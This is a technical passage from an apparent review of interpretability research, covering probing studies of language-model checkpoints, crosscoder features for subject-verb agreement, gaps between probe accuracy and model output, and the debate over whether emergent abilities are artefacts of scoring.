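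The Pythia series starts after a single update, when the parameters are still almost random. Each vector is largely a scrambled copy of the input word, and a probe can learn to match each copy to a lemma. It can learn inflection in the same way, since recognising "walked" is usually enough to know that it is in the past tense. High early accuracy is therefore not a sign that the models learned lemmas first and later forgot them. Pythia's flat inflection accuracy also starts from a high score that did not come from training, so the rise in selectivity better shows what changed.

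The OLMo-2 checkpoints probably start too late to capture the early rise in probe accuracy. The first was saved after 5,000 of 928,000 updates, when the model had already processed about 20 billion tokens. That is around 200 times as much text as the smaller RoBERTa models needed for their accuracy to level off on most grammatical labels.

### Adding noise to the vectors

Accuracy measures how many vectors lie on the correct side of the probe's dividing line, but not how far they are from it. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure that distance by adding noise. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 updates up to update 36,000.

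It uses four sets of sentence pairs. The author averaged the word vectors in each sentence and trained a linear probe on these averages to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The accuracies in the table are averages over the model's 16 layers, and "onset" is the first checkpoint at which this average reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

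| Property | Example of the contrast | Onset (updates) | Accuracy at 36,000 updates (%) | Accuracy from words alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "She betrayed / greeted the woman" | 1,000 | 96.0 | 86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent / terrible food" | 2,000 | 97.6 | 80 |
| Moral meaning in context | Lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 76.9 | 63 |
| Syntax | "handed the finished / handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 77.4 | 59 |

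The moral-word probe reached about 95% by update 4,000 and then hardly changed. The syntax probe started later and leveled off near 77%. The four onsets come in exactly the same order as the last column, so, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, they can't separate what the model learns first from what is easy to detect in single words. The later syntax onset therefore doesn't clearly contradict the usual finding that grammar comes first.

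#### Where the 77% ceiling comes from

Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the model or the probe itself limits the probe's accuracy. Averaging the word vectors removes most information about word order, and the two versions of the report sentence contain the same words. The probe can therefore distinguish them only to the extent that the model has already encoded the error in the individual vectors.

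Averaging over layers also lowers the reported accuracy. For moral meaning in context, the best single layer of the finished model reached 85.8%, nine points above the plateau in the table. The two figures come from different checkpoints and slightly different procedures, but they suggest that weak layers are part of the reason the plateau isn't higher.

The author proposes repeating the test on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If accuracy on moral meaning rose with size while accuracy on syntax did not, the author would conclude that the model was the bottleneck. This evidence would not be quite conclusive, because the longer vectors of larger models also help the probe.

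#### Critical noise

To measure fragility, Reblitz-Richardson trains the probe for a layer on clean vectors and then adds random noise to the test vectors, without retraining. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that increases in steps from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the last. Critical noise is the first level at which accuracy falls below 60%:

$$\sigma_\ell^{*} = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

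Here *f* is the probe for layer ℓ, *h* the layer's vectors, *A* the accuracy and *S* the set of noise levels. A high value means the two kinds of sentence lie far apart or differ in many directions, so mixing them up takes a lot of noise.

For moral words, average critical noise rose from 0.5 before training to 18.3 at update 4,000, then fell to 4.7 by update 36,000, although accuracy stayed the same. The late layers also tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as the early ones. Both results seemed to show changes that did not appear in the accuracy scores.

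But the typical size of the numbers in the vectors grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so the same noise disturbs an early layer much more than a late one. Rescaling every layer at every checkpoint to the same typical size before repeating the test shrank the gap between early and late layers to about a factor of two. The fall over training also disappeared, with critical noise at 13.8 at update 4,000 and 15.0 at update 36,000.

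Comparisons across checkpoints need rescaled noise, just as comparisons between layers do. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the size problem affects only comparisons between layers, so that unscaled noise is safe for following one layer through training, but the paper's own result contradicts this. Every average covers the same 16 layers, so if rescaling removes the fall over time, the numbers within those layers must have become smaller during training. Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that a great deal continues to change, which the rescaled figures for moral words do not support.

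Even rescaling might not work equally well in every model. Li and Subramani found that the largest values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the last layers of OLMo-2-7B. In a model with values that large, a few outliers would mostly determine the typical size.

#### What remains after rescaling

One experiment found a difference that did not show up in probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from update 1,000 and fine-tuned it separately on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. All three models ended with a probe accuracy of 74% or 75%. A more precise measure of noise tolerance, applied to rescaled vectors, gave 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from the fairy-tale model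 was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

A harder test than ordinary probe accuracy also supports a real plateau. For moral meaning in context, the author trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words. Accuracy rose from 55% to about 82% by update 9,000, then reached 83% at update 36,000 and 84.8% in the finished model. The first 36,000 updates cover only about 76 billion of the roughly 2.2 trillion training tokens, so the remaining 96% of training added less than two points.

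The datasets have only 200 to 240 pairs each. The test set for moral meaning has 40 pairs, so one sentence changes a layer's accuracy by more than a point. Four random train-test splits of the moral dataset gave onsets at 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 updates, while the syntax onset of 6,000 comes from a single split. The study therefore does not establish whether moral meaning or syntax came first. It has a single author, and other groups would need to repeat the results on larger datasets.

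### One feature dictionary for several checkpoints

In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut tried to identify what changes inside the vectors. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters, mainly through subject-verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose from chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until 286 billion. OLMo's mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer vectors kept changing until 3 trillion.

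The Pythia result also suggests an explanation for the 77% ceiling. OLMo-2 1B is about the same size as the Pythia model, and it had processed about 13 billion tokens when its syntax probe first reached 70%. Agreement is only one part of grammar, and the models differ in other ways, but it seems more likely that the probe failed to detect grammatical knowledge in OLMo-2 than that OLMo-2 lacked it.

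#### How a crosscoder works

The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint would produce separate dictionaries, with no way to tell which features match across them.

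A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It receives the vectors *x_c* that each checkpoint *c* produces for the same token, and combines them into a single list of feature strengths *f*. From this list it reconstructs the vector of every checkpoint:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

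ReLU sets negative values to zero. The weights *W* differ between checkpoints, so the same feature can point in a different direction in each of them, or have no effect in one. This takes care of vectors that have merely rotated during training. The training procedure penalises reconstruction errors and also the use of many features at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{c}\sum_i f_i\, \lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

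The second term multiplies the strength of each feature *i* by the length of its direction in each checkpoint and sums the results, weighted by λ. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder, which had 16,384 features, on middle-layer vectors from 400 million tokens. For Pythia's set of three checkpoints, about 215 features were active on a typical token.

They then estimated how much each feature contributes to agreement. After "The granddaughters of every customer", the model should prefer "don't" to "doesn't". A feature's effect is the change in this preference when the feature's strength is set to zero. They approximated these effects from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn. When they did remove the most important features, the rank correlations between the measured and estimated effects were mostly above 0.9. Finally, they divided a feature's effect at each checkpoint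 by the sum of its effects at all three.

#### From word endings to grammatical classes

The table shows these shares for some of Pythia's features. The researchers wrote the descriptions after reading the passages in which each feature was most active.

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
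| The ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical classes. The checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens have similar accuracy and share most of their most important features. But many other features mattered almost exclusively at one of the two, so the model kept changing how it handled agreement after its score levelled off. The shift was uneven, as the feature for "woman" became much less important and then partly recovered.

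Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right verb above the wrong one, so it could stay level while new features widen the gap between them. It could also stay level because the model might be computing the same rankings in a different way. The study doesn't connect the new features to better performance on harder tasks.

The multilingual model BLOOM allows a measure that depends less on how people describe features. The researchers took the ten features with the largest effects on number agreement in each language and counted how many the languages shared. Overlap was moderate at 6 billion training tokens, dipped for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion, and was clearly higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement, shared less with the other languages, and most of Hindi's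 overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets.

The method has several limits that matter most for the late features. When the researchers replaced Pythia's middle-layer vectors with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore misses the most information at the last checkpoint, where the claims about new features apply. The penalty on active features can also push a weak contribution to zero, so that a feature used at several checkpoints would seem specific to one. And because the crosscoder covers only the middle layer, a feature that moved out of that layer during training would seem to have vanished, and one that moved in would seem new. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found this kind of movement in BERT, so some of the features that seem to emerge or disappear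 in Pythia may only have moved between layers.

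## Whether models use what a probe can read

A probe can show that a model's vectors contain grammatical information, but the model may make little use of it when predicting words. In that case, a flat probe score would be poor evidence of whether the model's handling of grammar was still improving. Researchers have therefore compared probe scores with models' own predictions, both across finished models and across the checkpoints of a single model. These comparisons can only show whether good probe scores and good predictions occur in the same models and at the same time. Proving that a model uses the information would take an experiment that removes it.

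### Parse trees and BLiMP scores in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models whose vectors yield better parse trees also do better on BLiMP. They used 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 versions of T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder.

They trained three syntax probes on each model, using sentences from the Penn Treebank. One is the structural probe, which Pérez-Mayos and colleagues had used on the MiniBERTas. It multiplies every word's vector *h* by a learned matrix *B*, chosen so that the squared distance between two words matches *d*, the number of links between them in the sentence's dependency tree:

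$$\min_{B} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_{ij} - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2 \right|$$

In "The cats annoy Tim", for instance, "the" is one link from "cats" and two from "annoy". To score the probe, the researchers join the words of a new sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and measure the share of its links that are correct. The orthogonal probe does the same with a rotation and a rescaling in place of *B*. The head-word probe identifies the word that each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each link right.

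A model with generally better vectors might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, even if its syntax had no influence on its BLiMP score. The researchers therefore added a control probe whose task involves no syntax. Given two words with the same part of speech, it predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which do not depend on the sentence. They checked it on 500 words in ten sentences each, and its output for a word hardly varied across sentences.

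They then ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{probe score} + \epsilon$$

| Probe | β₁ | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Models that score ten percentage points higher on the structural probe score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and the probe accounts for roughly 5% of the variation between models. None of the three results is statistically significant. Adding the control probe to the structural probe's regression barely changed the fit, which was 0.051.

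Agarwal and colleagues conclude that what linear probes recover "does not at all predict" performance on such tests, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the threshold for significance is about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, which rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. The 23-model comparison also showed that BLiMP scores differ little between recent models, which leaves little variation for any probe to explain.

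#### The exception for reflexives

When the researchers repeated the regressions for each grammatical phenomenon, the syntax probes predicted accuracy on only one, anaphor agreement (for example, preferring "herself" to "himself" after "Katherine can't help"). The adjusted R² was 0.27 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.36 for the orthogonal one (p = 0.002), with p-values corrected for the number of phenomena tested. The probes did not predict accuracy on subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies, which should depend more on sentence structure.

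The authors distrust the exception, the anaphor result. Their control probe, which has no access to syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a probe can evidently correlate with a single phenomenon for no good reason. With so many regressions, the anaphor result could also be a chance finding that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both points are reasonable but indirect. On anaphor agreement itself, adding the control probe changed the structural probe's coefficient only from 0.165 to 0.168, so what the control measures does not explain the correlation. A better reason for doubt may be that "Katherine can't help herself" has only one possible antecedent, so finding it takes hardly any syntax.

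#### The links that should decide the answer

A tree score averages over every link in a sentence, and most of those links are irrelevant to a particular BLiMP pair. Agarwal and colleagues therefore examined single links that should matter, such as the one between subject and verb in an agreement test. They used four difficult test sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. For every sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the grammatical version.

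On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as unrelated outcomes would. For instance, if the probe found the link in 70% of sentences and the model chose correctly in 60%, the two would match in 54% by chance. This comparison is better evidence than the regressions because it checks the probe against the model sentence by sentence and doesn't depend on how much BLiMP averages vary.

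In a similar comparison across all 67 BLiMP test sets, the researchers checked whether the probe recovered more of the tree in sentences from pairs that the model judged correctly. The difference was significant in at least five models on only 8 of the sets.

### A probe for grammaticality itself

A parse tree is only one kind of grammatical information. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged each one by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling a stretch of five. Shuffling turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?" The probe receives only the vector of the sentence's last token, usually a punctuation mark.

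The researchers tested the probe on six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Although it had learned from crude artificial errors, it did better than the models' own probabilities on BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym. It did worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. This suggests the probe responds mainly to grammar.

The probe's advantage was clearest on unpaired sentences. With Gemma 2 9B, the English-trained probe scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. But on Dutch minimal pairs, the probabilities did better in all four models tested. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how likely its meaning is, but these factors matter less within a minimal pair.

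The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with the models' probabilities on BLiMP, at 0.23 to 0.31, so the probe does more than recover the probability from the vectors. But the probe learned from tens of thousands of sentences labelled for grammaticality, while the models' probabilities involved no such labels. Its success shows that the vectors contain a usable signal, but not that the models use it when they predict words.

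These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues. Wang and colleagues compared two scores within each model, while Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences in probe scores between models predict differences in BLiMP accuracy. Every model's vectors could contain a clear signal of grammaticality even if the models with the most readable trees were not the best at BLiMP.

The studies disagree about which measure to trust. Agarwal and colleagues call targeted tests such as BLiMP the "gold standard" for grammatical knowledge, but a test based on probabilities appears to miss some of what the vectors contain. How clearly the vectors mark errors may therefore keep changing while BLiMP scores stay flat. Wang and colleagues examined only finished models, so their results don't show whether this happens during training.

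### Features that RoBERTa encodes before it prefers them

A model might also encode a feature well but not use it when learning a new task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter*, for which they created the MiniBERTas. They fine-tuned the models on tasks whose training examples fit two rules equally well.

In one such task, every sentence labelled 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the", while every sentence labelled 0 has neither. A model can learn the labels perfectly from either feature. The researchers then tested it on sentences with only one of the two features, such as one with an "-ing" main verb but no "the". If the model labels that sentence 1, it has generalised from the linguistic feature, and if it labels it 0, from the surface feature. The researchers paired each of four linguistic features with each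 of five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalisation, to make 20 tasks.

The researchers also trained the models with unambiguous labels, which only one feature could predict, to check whether the models could detect that feature. Models pretrained on little text could detect most of the linguistic features. When the labels were ambiguous, though, the models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words tended to follow surface features. Only RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favoured the linguistic features with some regularity.

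A preference for linguistic features appeared in the same range of data as most of the SuperGLUE gains, long after most of the probe scores had levelled off. This is the best evidence that late improvement comes partly from models using grammar they had already learned. But at that scale, both this result and the SuperGLUE comparison depend on RoBERTa-base alone. The experiment also measures which features guide fine-tuning, and a model could rely on different ones when it predicts words.

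### A short delay for subject-verb agreement

Checkpoints allow a more direct test, since researchers can measure when a probe first succeeds and when the model's own output does. A delay is possible because the model turns its final vector *h* into predictions with one more matrix, the unembedding matrix or readout, which training also has to shape. The readout has a row of weights *w* for each token, and the token's score, or logit, is *h* · *w*. If *h′* and *w′* are the vector and the row at a later checkpoint, the change in the score has one part that comes from the vector and one that comes from the readout:

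$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h) \cdot w + h' \cdot (w' - w)$$

A model can start giving correct answers because its vectors have changed, its readout has changed, or both. A probe has its own weights, fitted directly to the labels, so it may succeed before the readout does.

*Learning to Read Out* follows the readout through 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. It also compares linear probes with the model's output on a range of tasks, using 24 checkpoints of the 1B and 6.9B Pythia models. In the simplest agreement task, the output is correct if the model gives "are" a higher score than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The table shows accuracy on the tasks where the probe started within 10 points of chance (50%), with one example from the 1B model.

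| Task | Probe, untrained model | Probe, update 512 | Output, update 512 | Output, update 2,000 | Output, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement (6.9B) | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement across a phrase such as "by the street" (6.9B) | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Agreement across "that admires the senators" (1B) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Reflexives from BLiMP (6.9B) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

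After 512 of 143,000 training updates, a probe of Pythia-6.9B could usually detect whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's output was still at chance. By the next checkpoint, at update 1,000, the output had also improved on the first two tasks. The probe was therefore ahead at only one checkpoint, and the output lagged by less than 1% of training.

The other rows show that the length of the delay depends on the construction, even within subject-verb agreement. On reflexives, the probe and the output improved together. With a relative clause between subject and verb, Pythia-1B at first usually preferred the wrong verb, and its output stayed less accurate than the probe throughout training.

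#### How much of the delay comes from the readout

To separate the readout from the vectors, the researchers decoded the vectors of one checkpoint with the readout of another. They tested Pythia-1B on Wikipedia text in nine languages, only 2.3% of it English. Decoding the vectors from update 256 with the readout from update 1,000, instead of their own, lowered the text-prediction loss by 1.50 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But on the English portion, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best available readout lowered it by only 0.05 nats.

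Swapping readouts did not help on simple agreement either, as no readout from another intermediate checkpoint scored above chance with Pythia-6.9B's vectors from update 512. The vectors had to change before a readout like the model's could use the information, so a slow readout cannot fully explain the delay in agreement.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the readout can cause a delay. The researchers trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. At the normal rate and at four times that rate, the gap between probe and output had closed by update 1,024, but at a quarter of the normal rate it took until update 2,048. The final losses were nearly the same. However, the probe predicted how common the next word would be, which is not a grammatical property, and each setting had only one training run.

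#### A probe that succeeds on an untrained model

The accuracy of 0.928 on an untrained Pythia-6.9B, mentioned at the start, comes from the same paper's test of indirect objects. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the model should prefer "Jane" to "Lisa". The probe predicts whether the recipient is the first or second name. Every prompt has a counterpart with the same words in a different order, so the words alone do not reveal the answer. A network with random parameters evidently preserves enough information about word order for a linear probe to find it.

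On this task, the output starts far below the probe and ends at 1.00. Much of the early gap therefore existed before the model had learned anything, so that part does not reflect anything the model had learned but could not yet use in its output.

The same problem affects comparisons of two numbers. Probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 on untrained models and about 1.00 at the end of training, while Pythia-6.9B's output finished between 0.45 and 0.63. A probe can learn from its labelled examples which number tokens tend to be larger, even if the model never compares the two numbers, so this large and lasting gap doesn't establish that the model has knowledge it fails to use.

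### A gap that widens during training

A model's output does not always catch up with what a probe can read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether models can keep track of which item goes with which name. A prompt lists six pairs, such as "Anna: sweep" and "Ben: paint", followed by some distracting words, and the model must then give one person's task. The study covers five sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with 7 to 14 checkpoints each.

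Unlike most grammar probes, this one separated small models from larger ones. In the models with at least 1 billion parameters, its accuracy rose during training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the two smaller models, it ended at or barely above 0.17, the accuracy of guessing among the six listed items. So a linear probe that tests for the right information can track an ability that appears only at a certain scale.

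The researchers also counted how often the probe was right when Pythia-1.4B answered incorrectly.

| Update | Wrong answers in 400 trials | Wrong answers on which the probe was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

Output accuracy rose only from 18% to 32%, while the share of output errors on which the probe was right more than tripled. The gap between probe and output was widest at the end of training, so this experiment doesn't show how long the output takes to catch up.

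#### A wrong answer does not mean lost information

It is tempting to conclude that the correct answer is in the vectors and gets lost in the readout. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why that doesn't follow. Let *Z* be the correct answer, *R* the final vector, *S* the scores the model gives to all the candidate answers, and *Ẑ* the candidate with the highest score. The model computes *S* from *R*, and *Ẑ* follows from *S*, so at each of these two steps the remaining uncertainty *H* about the correct answer can only stay the same or grow:

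$$H(Z \mid R) \;\le\; H(Z \mid S) \;\le\; H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$$

In their example, the model chooses between two answers, A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct, so it always answers A. B's score still shows which answer is correct, so the readout has not lost that information, even though a probe on the vectors would be right on every one of the model's errors.

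One test of whether the readout discards the answer compared two classifiers, one trained on Pythia-1.4B's final vectors and the other on its candidate scores. On 193 prompts the model got wrong at the last checkpoint, the classifiers were right 14% and 18% of the time, with no detectable difference in loss. This is no evidence that the readout discards the answer, but the test was weak. Both classifiers did about as well as guessing among the six listed items, probably because they had only 20 training examples per answer and the test prompts were worded differently.

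#### Pushing the vectors towards the right answer

In another experiment, the researchers used the probe's weights to find the direction from the model's wrong answer to the correct one, then moved the vector in that direction before the remaining layers processed it. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at update 1,000, 239 of 298 at update 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. Moving the vector equally far in a random direction corrected 5, 12 and 21 errors, respectively.

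By update 8,000, the later layers could already turn this direction into a correct answer. This suggests that in many of the model's errors, the signal is too weak or points to the wrong item. However, a strong artificial push along this direction does not show that the model uses it in ordinary processing.

### Delays outside language

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay between when a probe can read information and when the model can use it. The researchers altered OLMo 3 32B's vectors for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. They tested seven pretraining checkpoints and the released base model. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released model, the probe was correct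 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

Part of this gap also existed before training, since the probe scored 37.2% on the untrained network. The probe was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model was given none and had to answer a written question. A model this early in training may be unable to answer questions in this format. The agreement tests avoid this difficulty because they only compare the model's scores for two possible next words.

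Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. Each model had 206 to 256 checkpoints, except the largest, which had 117. Billa used linear probes to predict the correct next token from the last layer of the five smaller models. At the last checkpoint before a model's accuracy on a task rose above 50% and stayed above it, the probe was more accurate than the model's own output on every task. For example, in the smallest model, the probe scored 81% on copying five digits, while the output scored zero.

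However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the output counts as correct only if the whole answer is right, while the probe is scored on each token. A probe that is right on 81% of tokens would get five in a row right only about 35% of the time if its errors were independent. On two-digit addition, the smallest model's output scored 43% and the probe 75%. On the same assumption, a probe that is right on 75% of digits would get about 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers completely right, which removes most of the gap between the two scores.

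Billa also reports a lead of about 49,000 updates in Pythia-2.8B, based on 72 checkpoints. Billa measured this lead with RankMe rather than a probe. RankMe estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies. On a logical deduction task, it fell to its minimum at update 32 and recovered by update 1,000. The model still answered none of the questions correctly at update 10,000, but it answered 24% correctly at update 50,000 and 50% at update 143,000.

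The same dip occurred within the first 256 updates on all seven of the study's standard benchmarks, including subject-verb agreement. Since the dip comes at about the same time whatever the task, its long lead over logical deduction mostly reflects how late the model learned that ability. A researcher looking at RankMe at update 1,000 could not have predicted that the ability would appear 49,000 updates later.

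## Capabilities that arrive after grammar

Pythia-2.8B's late success at logical deduction is what researchers call emergent. Billa reports that the smaller Pythia-410M peaked at 28% on the same task after 100,000 updates, then fell to 4%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' curve.

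Many of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems and the model completes a new one without further training. On short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

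The list of emergent abilities also includes a linguistic one, measured by the word-sense test WiC. Given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but PaLM beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

The model size at which an ability appears also varies. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. In the 23-model comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored above chance on WiC, but the 14-billion-parameter version barely did.

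### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. The probability *p* of producing the right token then rises smoothly. But exact-match scoring gives credit only if all *L* tokens of an answer are right:

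$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-\ell}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

Here *c* and α are constants, and α is negative, so the loss falls as *N* grows. The last step assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but find that it fits the published curves reasonably well.

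In the invented example below, every answer is ten tokens long and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss.

| Parameters | Loss per token (nats) | Tokens right (%) | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20 | 8.0 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82 | 1.8 | 13.5 |
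| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90 | 1.0 | 36.8 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | 60.7 |

On a test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero and the third would get one or two right. The ability would seem to appear at around 10 billion parameters, although the loss did not change abruptly.

The same arithmetic can exaggerate the contrast between probes and harder tasks. Between the last two rows, per-token accuracy rises by only 5 points, which looks like levelling off, while the share of fully correct answers rises by 24. When a probe is scored on single tokens, as Billa's were, some of the difference between its curve and an exact-match benchmark's may come from the scoring.

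Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

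They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of its reported emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice scoring rule that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two rules, since common rules will account for many of the jumps anyway.

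Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose accuracy was near random. They still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why intermediate reasoning steps suddenly become better than random. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that emergent abilities cannot exist.

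In Billa's tests of small models throughout training, the log-probability of the right answer passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. When log-probability passed that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%, so the models were improving but could not yet do the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing continuously, which is partly a question of definition. A person who needs correct answers will see a jump, but a researcher trying to explain that jump should look for the gradual change behind it.

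### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on less text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on the tests, whatever their size.

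On eight of the twelve benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and the pronoun test WinoGrande, scores improved from the start. The exceptions were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, the three larger models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

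Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. If η is the threshold and *f* describes how the score improves below it, then:

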